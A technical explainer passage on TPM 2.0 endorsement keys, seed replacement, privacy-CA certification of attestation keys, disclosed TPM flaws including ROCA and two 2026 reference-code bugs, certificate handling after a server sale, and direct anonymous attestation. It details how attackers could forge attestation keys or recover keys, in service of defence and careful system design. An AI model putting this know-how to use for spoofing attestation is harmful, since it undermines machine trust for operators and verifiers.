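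**Measurement banks.** A TPM can keep several sets of platform configuration registers, called banks, each with a different hash algorithm. The firmware chooses the active banks with the command TPM2_PCR_Allocate, and the choice takes effect when the TPM next starts. If the hosting company had set the server to use only SHA-1, an old algorithm with known weaknesses, the next owner would have to change this in the firmware settings.

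An NV index can be a counter that only goes up. Software can use one to detect attempts to restore old data, such as an earlier version of a licence file. To prevent an attacker from resetting a counter by deleting and recreating it, the TPM usually stores the highest value that any deleted counter reached and starts new counters above it. This stored value survives a clear, leaving the next owner a faint trace of earlier use. The change history mentions other ways of setting a counter's first value, so some TPMs may behave differently.

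### Reports of changed endorsement keys on Dell computers

In January 2025, Patch My PC, which sells software-update tools for Windows, reported a Dell computer on which clearing the TPM appeared to change the EK. The tester recorded the machine's hardware details with a Microsoft script, cleared the TPM from the firmware menu and recorded them again. The public EK was different, and so was a Windows device identifier derived partly from it. HP and Lenovo machines did not show the change. Patch My PC links the fault to some Dell models with STMicroelectronics TPMs but gives no cause.

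If the endorsement seed had changed, the factory certificate would no longer match and the TPM could not prove that it was genuine. The test does not establish that the seed changed, because a TPM can have several EKs and Windows may have reported a different one after the clear. The firmware menu might also have done more than run TPM2_Clear. The tester could have checked by re-creating each EK from its template and comparing it with its certificate.

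Patch My PC thought the change probably explained attestation error 0x80070490, which users were seeing on Windows 11. But Microsoft's known issues page for Autopilot, its system for setting up new computers, lists the same code for an earlier fault in AMD's firmware TPMs. So the code alone is weak evidence of a changed EK.

Dell's *Unable to Enroll Latitude or Precision in Microsoft Intune* confirms that attestation failed on ten models after an update to TPM firmware 1.769, but gives a different explanation. Dell found that the enrolment process used the wrong NV index and did not load an intermediate certificate it needed. Only computers that shipped with Windows 10 and later moved to Windows 11 were affected, which suggests a software fault more than a changed seed. Dell does not mention clearing.

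In May 2025, Microsoft also confirmed a problem with some STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton TPMs that support 3072-bit RSA keys. By August, Microsoft had reported that the computer manufacturer had fixed it. Microsoft did not mention clearing or a changed EK in its description of this problem either.

Dell and Microsoft seem to disagree about the cause. Dell says a Windows update fixes the problem, but Microsoft's release notes for that update, *April 25, 2025—KB5055627(OS Build 26100.3915) Preview* (2025), list no TPM fix. In a discussion on an event page posted by Pearl-Angeles, Jason Sandys of Microsoft wrote that most TPM attestation problems come from the TPM hardware or its certificates. Neither company has confirmed that clearing the TPM changed an EK, so the Patch My PC result remains an unexplained observation from one machine.

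EK errors can also have more ordinary causes. Servers running ESXi, VMware's software for hosting virtual machines, may report that the TPM failed to create an EK. Dell's *PowerEdge* troubleshooting guide lists wrong firmware settings and a faulty TPM among the possible causes, and gives instructions for enabling the TPM hierarchy. If the bank sees this error after a clear, it should check those settings before concluding that the server has lost its identity. A copy of the public EK from before the clear would also help, because the bank could compare it with the key the TPM creates afterwards.

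## Can the permanent identity be replaced?

Some TPMs can replace their permanent identity. The command TPM2_ChangeEPS gives a TPM a new endorsement seed, which changes every endorsement key (EK). The TPM still works afterwards, but the manufacturer's certificates no longer match its keys, and the owner may have no way to get new certificates.

### What the command destroys

TPM2_ChangeEPS requires the platform authorization, so on an ordinary computer only the firmware can run it. The reference code from the Trusted Computing Group (2014) takes the new seed from the random number generator. According to the manual page for the matching Linux command (tpm2-tools, *tpm2_changeeps*), the command also removes the endorsement objects from the TPM's working and persistent memory.

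On the bank's server, the two commands would have almost opposite effects:

| Item | After TPM2_Clear | After TPM2_ChangeEPS |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed disk key in the storage hierarchy | Lost | Still works |
| Manufacturer's EK | The TPM can re-create it | Lost for good |
| EK certificate in a platform-created NV index | Still there and matches the EK | Still there but matches no key |
| Factory identity keys, if they are endorsement primary keys | The TPM can re-create them | Lost for good |
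| Hosting company's own endorsement primary keys | The TPM can re-create them | Lost for good |

The manufacturer's signature on the EK certificate remains valid, but it certifies a key that the TPM no longer has, so the TPM cannot decrypt a secret that a verifier encrypts to the old EK. Other certificates that rely on the EK certificate also fail. For example, a platform certificate, with which a computer's manufacturer vouches for a whole machine, may identify the TPM by its EK certificate.

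An attestation key (AK) in the storage hierarchy would survive, and its own certificate would still match it. But when that certificate expired, the issuer would have no valid EK certificate to check before renewing it.

### Reasons to replace the seed, and reasons to keep it

The Trusted Computing Group gives two reasons for creating a new seed. A refurbisher might want to erase the existing endorsement keys (EKs) before selling a machine, so that nobody can use them to link the new user to the old one. Replacing the seed would also remove any endorsement primary keys that an earlier owner left behind.

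The other case is a severe flaw in the TPM's firmware. An attacker who has copied an EK can imitate that TPM in software, even after the real TPM is patched. Once the seed is changed, the TPM no longer uses the stolen key. However, the old certificate still carries a valid signature, so the attacker can keep using the copied key until verifiers stop accepting that certificate. The certificate must therefore be revoked when the seed is changed.

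However, a machine with a new seed can no longer prove that it contains a genuine TPM. For servers and similar devices, the Trusted Computing Group requires the seed to be permanent, because the rest of the device's identity depends on the EK. Under that rule, the bank's server should never get a new seed.

Manufacturers can enforce this in several ways. The firmware can simply not offer the command, or it can switch off the platform hierarchy before the operating system starts, which disables everything that needs platform authorization. The manufacturer can also add the command to those that require physical presence.

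### How many TPMs have the command?

There seems to be no published figure for how many TPMs support the command. The *TPMScan* study measured support for several other commands but gives no result for this one. The Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Specific Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2025), a release candidate, makes the command optional for PCs but notes that a TPM might need it to pass a FIPS 140 evaluation. *TPMScan* found 27 FIPS 140 certification documents for version 2.0 TPMs, so some products probably have the command for this reason.

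The other evidence is informal. In Roberts and Struk's mailing-list thread *Device Identity Attestation with tpm2-tools* (2020), William Roberts of Intel wrote that the same parameters give the same EK "99+% of the time". Roberts called a changed seed rare and had never seen one "in the wild". Another participant pointed out that Intel's recovery tools for security advisory SA-00086 involve regenerating the endorsement seed. Owners had to do this after patching the Management Engine, a separate processor in Intel chipsets that also runs Intel's firmware TPM.

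Anyone with access to a TPM can read its list of supported commands, as Roberts recommended. Even if the command is listed, the owner can use it only if the computer's firmware offers it.

### Certifying a new key outside the factory

An EK certificate is useful because the manufacturer knew, when signing it, that the key belonged to a real TPM. For a key created later, the issuer may have only a message from a remote computer, and software that imitates a TPM could send the same message. The Trusted Computing Group requires anyone issuing an EK certificate to be satisfied first that the key came from a genuine TPM. It allows manufacturers to certify keys after a change of seed but does not require them to. The example protocol it cites was available only for TPM 1.2 at the time of the 2024 draft.

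A refurbisher could inspect the machine and issue its own certificate for the new EK. Verifiers would then have to trust the refurbisher as much as they trust the manufacturer, and few have reason to do so.

The TPM standard's remedy is cross-certification between the platform and endorsement hierarchies. Each has its own seed, so a key in one can vouch for a new key in the other:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer certifies a signing key in the platform hierarchy as well as the EK.
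2. Later, the firmware replaces the endorsement seed, and the TPM creates a new EK.
3. The platform key signs a statement that the same TPM created the new EK.
4. A certificate authority checks the statement and the platform key's certificate, then issues a certificate for the new EK.

If the firmware replaces the platform seed instead, the endorsement hierarchy can attest to a new platform key in the same way. The method fails if both seeds change before either hierarchy has attested to a key in the other. It also requires a certified platform key, firmware that uses it and an authority willing to issue the new certificate.

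Cross-certification suits refurbishment better than recovery from an attack. A flaw that exposed the endorsement seed could well have exposed the platform seed too, and an attacker with the platform key could vouch for any EK. Even in refurbishment, the certificate authority can link the machine's old and new identities, because it sees the same platform key.

The earlier TPM 1.2 supported a revocable EK. Whoever created the EK could make it revocable and set a secret reset value. Someone with that value and physical access to the machine could later delete the EK, and the TPM could then generate another. The feature was optional, and it could not remove an EK that the manufacturer had created as permanent. A replacement EK also had no factory certificate, so the recertification problem was the same.

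### The ROCA flaw in Infineon chips

In 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw, known as ROCA, in the way Infineon's security chips generated RSA keys. Infineon had used the faulty method since 2004. It chose each prime in the form

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a fixed product of small primes, and only the whole numbers k and a vary. This allows far fewer primes than a properly random search, and an attacker can find the private key from the public key at a practical cost.

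The form also leaves a fingerprint. An RSA public key contains N, the product of two primes. If the second prime uses the exponent b in place of a, then

N mod M = 65537^(a+b) mod M

An ordinary key almost never satisfies this equation, so anyone can quickly test whether a public key is weak.

*TPMScan* found the fingerprint in keys from Infineon's version 2.0 TPMs with firmware up to 5.61.10.57600 and 7.61.10.57600, but does not estimate how many machines had these versions. A corrected version, 7.62, received its security certificate within six months after the researchers privately warned Infineon, a pace the study calls notably fast.

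The weak keys were RSA keys that the TPM had generated itself, which could include storage root keys and AKs. The manufacturer's EKs seem to have been unaffected. *TPMScan*'s data included two EKs from affected versions, and neither had the fingerprint, probably because Infineon had generated them on other equipment and injected them. Two keys are a small sample, but the study also found clear signs of injection among 225 EKs from a later Infineon version.

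If the EKs were sound, their certificates remained good and owners had no reason to replace the endorsement seed. Running TPM2_ChangeEPS on an unpatched chip could have made things worse, because the chip would have used the faulty method to generate its new RSA EK.

Owners did have to replace their own RSA keys. New firmware does not repair an old key, because an attacker needs only the public half, which others may already have. An owner had to update the firmware first, then clear the TPM, create new keys and get new certificates for any AKs. Clearing the TPM and creating new keys before the update would have produced more weak keys.

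*TPMScan* also reported a flaw in some Intel firmware TPMs that an update cannot fully repair. Each elliptic-curve signature needs a secret random number, and in these versions the last 32 bits of that number never changed. The researchers could calculate the private key from nine signatures. Later firmware does not have this fault, but anyone who kept nine old signatures from one key can still recover that key.

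A TPM derives primary signing keys in the endorsement hierarchy from a permanent seed, so it may recreate an exposed key even after an update and a clear, unless the owner changes the "unique" field in the key's template. A signing key with a factory certificate is harder to replace because the certificate covers only that key.

Neither flaw revealed the seed. A TPM derives keys from the seed in a way that is not practical to reverse, so learning one key does not give an attacker the others. But an attacker who reads the seed from the TPM's memory can calculate all of them, including keys made from new templates.

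### Endorsement keys that change with the firmware

A TPM with firmware-limited EKs can recover from a serious firmware flaw without TPM2_ChangeEPS. Its bootloader derives a different EK for each firmware version, using a secret that the old firmware never has access to. Attackers who stole every secret the old firmware could access would therefore still be unable to calculate the EK for the patched version.

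This design also provides a way to certify a new EK after the TPM has left the factory. In the Trusted Computing Group's example, the manufacturer certifies the bootloader's signing key once, and the bootloader then certifies the new EK after each update. A verifier follows the chain from the manufacturer to the bootloader to the EK.

The approach has drawbacks. Even an update that only adds a feature makes all certificates for the previous EK useless. A flaw in the bootloader could expose the secret the scheme depends on. A refurbisher gains little without a firmware update. Support may also be limited, because the approach was added to the standard only in 2024, in version 1.83, and the Trusted Computing Group's PC profile does not require it.

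### Checking the firmware version with an ordinary EK

For TPMs without firmware-limited keys, the Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) describes how a verifier can learn the firmware version before it certifies an AK. The usual procedure for certifying an AK shows that the AK and the EK are in the same TPM, but not which firmware that TPM is running. The new procedure adds this information without any extra messages:

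1. The verifier checks the EK certificate, creates a random HMAC key and encrypts it to the EK.
2. The owner's computer has the TPM import the HMAC key, which only the TPM with that EK can do.
3. The TPM uses the HMAC key to sign a statement about the AK. It adds its firmware version, as it does to every statement of this kind.
4. The verifier, which still has the HMAC key, checks the statement and decides whether to accept that version.

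Like an AK, the HMAC key cannot sign a false statement prepared by software. The verifier has the same key and could forge such a statement, but it would deceive only itself.

A shorter variant leaves out the AK and has the TPM use the HMAC key to sign a statement about that key. A company could use this to check whether a firmware update took effect on each of its servers or was interrupted or bypassed.

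Both versions of the procedure depend on an EK that a firmware update normally leaves unchanged. If the old firmware let an attacker copy the EK, the attacker could decrypt the HMAC key outside the TPM and report any firmware version. The procedure can therefore detect an unpatched TPM, but it cannot restore trust in one whose EK has already leaked.

### Endorsement keys for a world with quantum computers

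A large quantum computer could calculate the private key of an RSA or elliptic-curve endorsement key (EK) from its public key. It should not be able to recover the seed from that private key, so the same seed can still produce a safe EK of another type, such as the ML-KEM keys that version 185 of the standard allows. The Trusted Computing Group argues that an ML-KEM EK is already useful because it protects traffic that an attacker records today, hoping to decrypt it later.

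The release candidate of the Trusted Computing Group's PC profile does not require manufacturers to install EK certificates in the TPM. A manufacturer that does install them must include at least one for an ML-KEM key and one for either a 3072-bit RSA key or a key on the P-384 elliptic curve. The group has since published the profile as version 1.07, and the group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026) gives corrections to that version. A separate EK profile defines the certificate format, and the group lists its latest version, 2.7, as last updated in March 2026.

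The new certificates are much larger. The largest permitted ML-KEM public key takes 1,568 bytes, and the ML-DSA signature on its certificate takes 4,627. PC TPMs must therefore accept NV indices of at least 8,500 bytes. The private key needs little space because the TPM can store a 64-byte seed and recompute the rest.

A manufacturer may also sell a TPM whose ML-KEM certificates become available only after a firmware update. The EK certificate then includes the firmware version the TPM needs. The manufacturer could avoid having to certify the future key in the field by calculating it from the endorsement seed before the TPM leaves the factory.

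The TPM in a server resold today probably has no ML-KEM certificate. If a firmware update added ML-KEM support, the existing EK could help to show that a new ML-KEM EK belonged to the same TPM, much as in cross-certification. This would have to happen while the old EK was still secure, because once an attacker could calculate its private key, a certificate authority could no longer tell whether a request came from the TPM.

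## How does a privacy CA certify an owner's attestation key?

After clearing the server's TPM, the bank has an endorsement key (EK) that the manufacturer vouches for, but no attestation key (AK). It can create an AK within seconds, but others have no reason to trust it, because any program can generate a key pair and claim the key pair came from a TPM. A privacy CA checks the EK and then issues a certificate for the AK that does not identify the EK. The Trusted Computing Group now calls this an attestation CA.

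### Why the endorsement key does not sign attestations

If a TPM signed every attestation with its EK, verifiers could pool their records and track the machine. tpm2-software, the open-source project behind tpm2-tools, gives the example of a smart lock that relies on different companies for two-factor login, face recognition and device logs. If the lock used the same key with all of them, an analytics firm could work out that the owner logs in by face and uses the lock at certain times of day.

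Using separate AKs makes it harder to track a machine by its key. If the machine uses one AK per verifier, an online shop can recognise it when it returns but cannot match its key with another company's records. If it uses a new AK for every attestation, even a single verifier cannot use the key to tell that two attestations came from the same machine, but the machine needs the CA to certify a key each time.

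The usual EK can only decrypt, so it cannot sign a statement that a particular AK is in the same TPM. The CA therefore encrypts a secret to the EK so that the TPM releases it only if the AK is present too. A TPM with a signing EK can sign the statement using TPM2_Certify.

### What makes a key an attestation key

Anyone who can create keys on a TPM can create an AK. What makes it an AK is a set of attributes in its public area, the part of the key that describes it to others:

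| Attribute | Setting for an AK | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| sign | On | The key can sign |
| decrypt | Off | The key cannot decrypt |
| restricted | On | The key signs only hashes that the TPM computed |
| fixedTPM | On | The private half can never move to another TPM |
| fixedParent | On | Nobody can move the key to another parent |

The "restricted" attribute stops an AK from signing outside data that begins with the marker for the TPM's own statements. The TPM enforces this by issuing a ticket when it hashes outside data that does not begin with the marker. It signs that hash with the AK only if the program presents the ticket.

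Malware could get the AK to sign a false report that lacks the marker, but a verifier that checks for the marker will see that the TPM did not generate the report. Without the "restricted" attribute, the key would sign any hash, and the Trusted Computing Group warns that a verifier would then be trusting whoever knows the key's password.

The fixedTPM attribute also stops the malware from exporting the AK's private key. With that key, the malware could sign false reports in ordinary software, where no ticket is needed.

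A program can write any attributes into the description of a fake key, so the CA has to check both that the attributes are right and that a real TPM enforces them.

### The exchange between the server and the CA

For the bank's server, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The server's TPM creates an AK. The server sends the CA the EK certificate and the AK's public area.
2. The CA checks the manufacturer's signature on the EK certificate and the attributes in the AK's public area.
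3. The CA picks a random secret and runs TPM2_MakeCredential, which encrypts the secret for this EK and this AK. The CA sends the result to the server as a challenge.
4. The server loads both keys into the TPM and runs TPM2_ActivateCredential. The TPM returns the secret only if it holds the private halves of both keys.
5. The server sends the secret back, and the CA issues a certificate for the AK.

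TPM2_MakeCredential uses only public keys and values that the CA chooses, so the CA can do the same calculation in software without a TPM. TPM2_ActivateCredential must run on the TPM, because the EK is a restricted key and the TPM's ordinary decryption command does not work with it.

The fourth step requires user-role authorization for the EK and administrator-role authorization for the AK, according to the tutorial *TPM2 ActivateCredential*. So with the older EK templates, a program without the endorsement authorization cannot tie a new AK to the bank's EK.

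A CA could save a round trip by sending the AK certificate with the challenge, encrypted with the secret. tpm.dev's *Attestation* (2021), a tutorial on attesting company servers, warns that this is unsafe if the CA also publishes its certificates in a public log. An attacker could submit a stranger's EK certificate with a software key presented as an AK. The attacker could not decrypt the CA's reply, but could copy the certificate from the log and so have a valid certificate for a key that was never in a TPM. A CA can avoid this by waiting for the requester to return the secret before issuing the certificate.

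In tpm.dev's design, the server also sends a signed report of its boot measurements in the first message. The CA can use this report to refuse a certificate to a server with unknown firmware, but it cannot rely on the signature until the challenge has shown that the AK belongs to a genuine TPM.

### How the challenge is tied to one key

Every key in a TPM has a Name, which depends on its whole public area:

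Name = hash algorithm identifier ‖ H(public area)

Changing any attribute of the AK would therefore change its Name.

The CA also needs a seed, a one-time secret recoverable only with the EK's private half. With an RSA EK, the CA chooses a random seed and encrypts it to the EK. With an elliptic-curve EK, the CA derives the seed from a one-time key exchange. Both methods include the label "IDENTITY" so that nobody can use a package made for another purpose, such as importing a key, as a challenge. One passage in the 2019 text of the standard gives the label as "INTEGRITY", but the Trusted Computing Group's 2026 errata use "IDENTITY".

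The CA then makes four calculations, in which CV (credential value) is the secret:

symKey = KDFa(ekNameAlg, seed, "STORAGE", Name, NULL, bits)

encIdentity = CFB(symKey, 0, CV)

HMACkey = KDFa(ekNameAlg, seed, "INTEGRITY", NULL, NULL, bits)

identityHMAC = HMAC(HMACkey, encIdentity ‖ Name)

KDFa derives a key from a secret, ekNameAlg is the EK's hash algorithm, and "bits" is the length of the key the CA needs. CFB, a way of using a symmetric cipher, normally needs a fresh starting value for each message, but zero is safe here because each challenge has a new key. The CA sends the encrypted secret, the HMAC and the protected seed.

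The TPM recovers the seed with the EK and repeats the calculations, using the Name of the loaded AK. If the HMAC matches, the TPM decrypts the secret and returns it.

Suppose an intruder on the bank's server wants a certificate for a key made in software. The intruder writes a public area with all the right attributes and sends it to the CA with the server's genuine EK certificate. The CA cannot tell that anything is wrong, and returns a challenge for the fake key's Name. The intruder could then try several things:

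- **Load a genuine AK instead.** Its Name is different, so the HMAC does not match and the TPM returns an error.
- **Load the fake key.** The TPM does not accept a private key from outside if the public area has fixedTPM on.
- **Switch fixedTPM off.** The TPM might now accept the key, but its Name has changed, so it no longer fits the challenge. The CA would also have refused to certify a key with that setting.
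- **Put another Name in the challenge.** This requires a new HMAC, and the intruder does not have the seed from which the HMAC key comes.

The encryption key also depends on the Name, so even a TPM that skipped the HMAC check would get a meaningless result if the wrong AK were loaded.

### What each party learns

The CA learns that a certain AK and a certain EK belong to the same TPM, and when the server applied for the certificate. It does not learn what the AK signs later. A verifier sees the AK, its certificate and the contents of each attestation, and can tell from the certificate that some genuine TPM holds the key. The bank can accidentally let verifiers link the server's attestations, however many AKs the server uses, if the certificate contains the server's host name or the server always connects from the same network address.

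A less obvious leak is the qualified name, a digest of the Names of a key and all its ancestors. According to tpm2-software, every signed report of boot measurements includes the AK's qualified name. If the AK is a child of the EK, a verifier with a list of EK public keys could calculate the qualified name each would produce and look for a match. An AK under the storage root key avoids this test because that key is not on any manufacturer's list.

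tpm2-software has published a worked example with a device, a privacy CA and a service provider. The project warns that it has not evaluated the code for production use, but the example shows how the roles can fit together:

1. To register a device, the service provider creates a random token and gives it to the CA. The CA passes the token to the device only after checking the EK certificate and completing a challenge. The device then shows the token to the provider.
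2. When the device wants a service, it creates a new AK and goes through a second challenge, with a new token.
3. The provider sends a nonce, and the device returns a report of its boot measurements signed with the AK.

After registration, the provider knows only that some device has registered a valid EK with the CA. However, the CA takes part in every request and receives the tokens from the provider, so it could record which services each device uses and when. If the device had a reusable certificate instead, the CA would not need to know where the device used it.

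### Is it safe to trust the CA?

The main objection is that the CA learns which EK each AK belongs to. The CA, or anyone who obtains its records, can therefore link a TPM's AKs to one another, which using separate AKs was meant to prevent. A dishonest or careless CA could also certify software keys, and verifiers could not tell them from keys in a TPM. And if the CA is offline, no machine can get a certificate for a new AK.

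One reply is to have separate organisations run the CA and the verifiers, as in tpm2-software's example. This protects privacy only while the two don't share data, and a court order or a break-in at both would defeat it. If the bank runs both for its own servers, the CA gives it no privacy, but it probably doesn't need any because it already knows which servers it has.

The CA could also promise to delete its record of each EK after issuing the certificate, but owners cannot check that it has done so. Deletion would make revocation harder, because if someone later stole a TPM's secrets, the CA could not look up which AKs it had certified for that TPM.

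The Trusted Computing Group points out that the CA cannot prove the link to anyone else, because the TPM signs nothing during the exchange and the CA could have made up the whole record. This lack of proof might help an owner in a legal dispute, but a data broker would probably believe the CA's records anyway. The argument is also weaker for an AK created under the EK, because the reports it signs include its qualified name, which is evidence of the link.

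For stronger protection, the server can send its own EK certificate along with several genuine ones from other TPMs. The CA encrypts the same secret to every EK, and only one TPM needs to answer. The Trusted Computing Group describes this as a privacy-preserving mode. An honest CA learns only that the AK belongs to one of the TPMs on the list, but a dishonest CA could identify which one by sending a different secret to each EK and seeing which secret came back. The CA also has to trust every TPM on the list, because it does not know which one holds the AK.

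Longer-lived certificates reduce the need for the CA to be online, but a stolen or resold machine may keep a valid certificate for longer. If a data centre's servers must attest before they can start, one failed service could keep them all from starting. tpm.dev recommends keeping a local copy of the attestation database and synchronising it during normal operation. Direct anonymous attestation, covered in the next section, is meant to avoid giving any CA a list of AKs and their EKs.

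### Two flaws disclosed in 2026

A CA also depends on the TPM's code being correct. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (August 2026) disclosed a flaw in the reference code up to version 184. Because the code did not fully erase a memory slot before reusing it, a TPM could vouch for a key that it did not hold. Someone with administrator access to a machine could get a CA to certify a software key and then use that key to sign false reports about the machine.

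The second flaw was in RSA decryption, which took slightly different amounts of time depending on secret data. A local attacker with high privileges could measure these differences to decrypt data sent to an RSA EK, including a CA's challenge.

The CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) lists AMD and Intel as affected by both flaws. On 12 August, it still listed the status of 31 of its 37 vendors as unknown, including the TPM manufacturers Infineon and Nuvoton. Earlier versions of the free TPM software libtpms already included a fix for the first flaw.

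CAs can protect themselves from the first flaw before TPMs are patched. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) recommends switching to the exchange with an imported HMAC key, described in the previous section. The CA also has to check that the AK's Name and qualified name, both included in the TPM's statement, are different. They are equal only if the key is outside the TPM.

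A CA that cannot switch can use the label "IDENTITY2" in its challenges to TPMs with affected firmware versions. Only a patched TPM can answer such a challenge, so this method does not help with TPMs that have no update yet.

For the second flaw, the group recommends elliptic-curve EKs, which the flaw does not affect. PC TPMs have had to support elliptic curves since 2015. A CA that still needs RSA can set a time limit for answering its challenge, since the attack takes about one RSA operation for each bit it recovers. If an operation takes 100 milliseconds, a limit of 100 seconds allows about 1,000 operations, less than half the number an attacker needs for a 2048-bit challenge.

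### What happens to the certificates after a sale

When the hosting company clears the server's TPM before selling it, the CA receives no notice. The AK certificates remain formally valid until they expire or the CA revokes them. Whether anyone can still use them depends on where the AK came from:

| How the AK was made | The key after a clear | The hosting company's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Under the storage root key or the EK | Destroyed | Valid, but nobody can sign with the key |
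| As a primary key in the endorsement hierarchy | The bank can re-create it | Valid, and matches a working key |
| In software, using the 2026 flaw | Unaffected | Valid, and matches a key that someone keeps elsewhere |

If the clear destroyed the AK, the leftover certificate is mostly a record-keeping problem, because nonces prevent anyone from reusing the key's old attestations.

An AK that the bank can re-create is more serious. The tpm.dev tutorial notes that a server's AK certificate would normally include the server's host name. If the certificate names one of the hosting company's machines, the bank could attest under that name. The TPM would report the bank's software accurately, but verifiers would think the report came from the hosting company.

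Some attestation services give network passwords or disk-encryption keys to machines that pass. If the bank's server ran the same standard software as before, the hosting company's service might send it such secrets. Each report includes a count of restarts, which clearing the TPM resets to zero, so a verifier might notice the change of owner. To do so, it must store the last count for every machine, and tpm.dev warns that keeping such data up to date across several attestation servers is complicated.

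Factory-certified attestation keys (AKs) can be re-created too, but they are meant to be, and their certificates describe the device, which stays the same after a sale. Naming an owner in the certificate for such a key causes the problem. If anyone can re-create an AK in the endorsement hierarchy, its certificate should contain only facts that will remain true for the next owner.

The AK's public area does not show whether the AK is a primary key, but a CA can find out from the qualified name. A primary key's qualified name depends only on its own Name and the hierarchy's identifier, so the CA can calculate what it would be in the endorsement hierarchy and compare that with the qualified name in the TPM's statement. If they match, the CA can refuse to put an owner's name in the certificate.

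Clearing the TPM cannot erase the software key in the last row of the table. The CA can look for such keys by having the TPM load and attest to each AK the CA has already certified, as the Trusted Computing Group suggests. The CA has to do this before the sale, because after a clear, a genuine AK under the storage root key will also fail to load.

### Enrolling the server again

The hosting company should deal with its certificates before it clears the TPM:

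1. List the server's AK certificates and ask the CA to revoke them. If the CA expects the AK to sign the request, this has to happen while the AK still works.
2. Ask the CA and the company's own verifiers to remove the server from their records.
3. Clear the TPM.

The hosting company can use its own list of attestation key certificates to have them revoked, even if the CA has deleted its records of EKs. The EK certificate should stay valid because the bank will need it.

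The second step matters because the attestation database in tpm.dev's design links each EK to one device. If the old entry is still there when the bank applies to the same service, the service might reject the server or treat it as the hosting company's machine.

A correct answer to the CA's challenge shows only that the applicant can use the TPM, which is equally true of a thief. The CA therefore needs other evidence of ownership, such as a notice from the hosting company that it has sold the server, or an order from a known customer. It should also issue short-lived certificates in case sellers forget to revoke them. An unrevoked 30-day certificate can mislead verifiers for at most 30 days after the sale.

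A CA can also ask for evidence that the bank's AK is new. In the exchange with the HMAC key, the CA can send a nonce before the server creates the AK. The TPM includes the nonce in its record of the key's creation and can certify that record with the command TPM2_CertifyCreation. The Trusted Computing Group says this can prove that the AK is more recent than the nonce. The proof works for a key made under a parent, because the TPM generates such keys at random. But re-creating an old primary key would produce a new record for the same key, so the CA should also check the qualified name.

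The bank should start again from the EK and ignore any AK certificates that come with the server. After clearing the TPM, it should install any firmware update that fixes the 2026 flaws, since a CA may refuse an unpatched TPM. It can then set the endorsement password, create an AK under a new storage root key and ask a CA that its own verifiers trust to certify the AK. If it chooses the hosting company's CA, that CA may be able to tell from the EK that both companies' AKs came from the same TPM.

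## How does direct anonymous attestation hide which TPM signed?

A privacy CA can link every attestation key (AK) it certifies to a TPM's endorsement key (EK). Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) doesn't require anyone to have that ability. A TPM joins a group once and then signs as a member. Verifiers can check that some member signed, but neither they nor the party that admitted the TPM can tell which one.

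### From one shared key to a group

A usable scheme has to hide which honest TPM signed and still let verifiers reject compromised TPMs. Putting the same signing key in every TPM would be the simplest way to make them indistinguishable, but *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) points out that if an attacker extracted the key from one TPM and published it, verifiers could no longer tell real TPMs from fakes.

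Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published such a scheme in 2004, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted it for TPM 1.2. Each TPM has its own secret, and an organisation called the issuer certifies that secret without seeing it. To sign, the TPM proves that it has a certified secret without revealing the secret or the certificate.

Cryptographers call this a group signature. In many such schemes, the group's manager can "open" a signature to identify the signer, but DAA leaves this function out. Even if a court ordered the issuer to hand over its list of members, the issuer could not tell which member made a particular signature.

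The 2004 scheme used RSA arithmetic. *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation and a Concrete Scheme* (Brickell, Chen and Li, 2008) proposed a version that uses pairings, a tool from elliptic-curve cryptography. Elliptic-curve schemes need much less computation, and TPM 2.0 switched to them under the name ECDAA. The TPM now performs only one simple proof, which software on the computer (the host) can extend into several DAA schemes.

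### The proof inside the TPM

The TPM's part is a Schnorr proof, which shows that someone knows a secret number f without revealing it. In the equations below, g^f means combining a point g on an elliptic curve with itself f times. This is easy to compute, but finding f from g and g^f is impractical. If the public key is Q = g^f, the signer picks a random number r and calculates

t = g^r

c = H(t ‖ message)

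s = r + c·f

The signature is the pair (c, s). The verifier calculates t as g^s / Q^c and checks that hashing t with the message gives c. Nobody can find a matching s without f, and s reveals nothing about f because the random r masks it.

The TPM must never use the same r twice. If it did, subtracting one signature from the other would give s₁ − s₂ = (c₁ − c₂)·f, and anyone could solve for f. The Trusted Computing Group therefore requires the TPM to track these random values and refuse to reuse any.

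An ordinary Schnorr signature would identify the TPM, because the verifier needs Q to check it. DAA proves knowledge of f without showing Q.

### Joining the group

Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, in *One TPM to Bind Them All*, describe two elliptic-curve schemes, of which the shorter works as follows. Its security rests on a pairing, a function e with the property

e(u^a, v^b) = e(u, v)^(a·b)

A pairing lets a verifier check that hidden exponents fit together. The issuer has two secret numbers, x and y, and publishes X = g₂^x and Y = g₂^y, where g₂ is a fixed public point. When the bank's server joins the group:

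1. The issuer sends a nonce n, and both sides turn it into a curve point, B = Point(0 ‖ n).
2. The TPM calculates D = B^f. The server sends D with a proof that D contains the same f as the TPM's DAA public key.
3. The issuer uses the EK to check that this public key belongs to a genuine TPM.
4. The issuer calculates A = B^(1/y) and C = (A·D)^x and returns them. The credential is the set A, B, C, D.

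The issuer learns which machine joined, because it sees the EK, but it never learns f.

### Signing and verifying

To sign, the host first disguises the credential. It picks a new random number z and raises all four parts to that power, which gives A′, B′, C′ and D′. The signature also contains a pseudonym:

nym = Point(1 ‖ basename)^f

The basename is a string that sets how far signatures can be linked. The TPM and the host then make a Schnorr proof that the same f appears in both D′ = B′^f and the pseudonym, with the message included in the hash. The verifier checks this proof and two equations:

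e(A′, Y) = e(B′, g₂)

e(C′, g₂) = e(A′·D′, X)

In the first equation, the y in Y cancels the 1/y that the issuer put into A. The second equation holds only if the issuer applied x to this particular f. Both hold for every value of z, so the verifier learns that the issuer certified the signer but not which credential the signer used.

The issuer could keep every B and D and try to match them with the B′ and D′ in a signature. To do this, it would have to tell whether the two pairs of points share the same hidden exponent, which is the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem. Nobody knows a practical way to solve it on suitable curves with ordinary computers.

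The 0 and 1 in front of the nonce and the basename also protect privacy. Without them, a dishonest issuer could send a verifier's basename as the nonce. D would then be the server's pseudonym at that verifier, and the issuer would know which server it belonged to.

### How the TPM and the host divide the work

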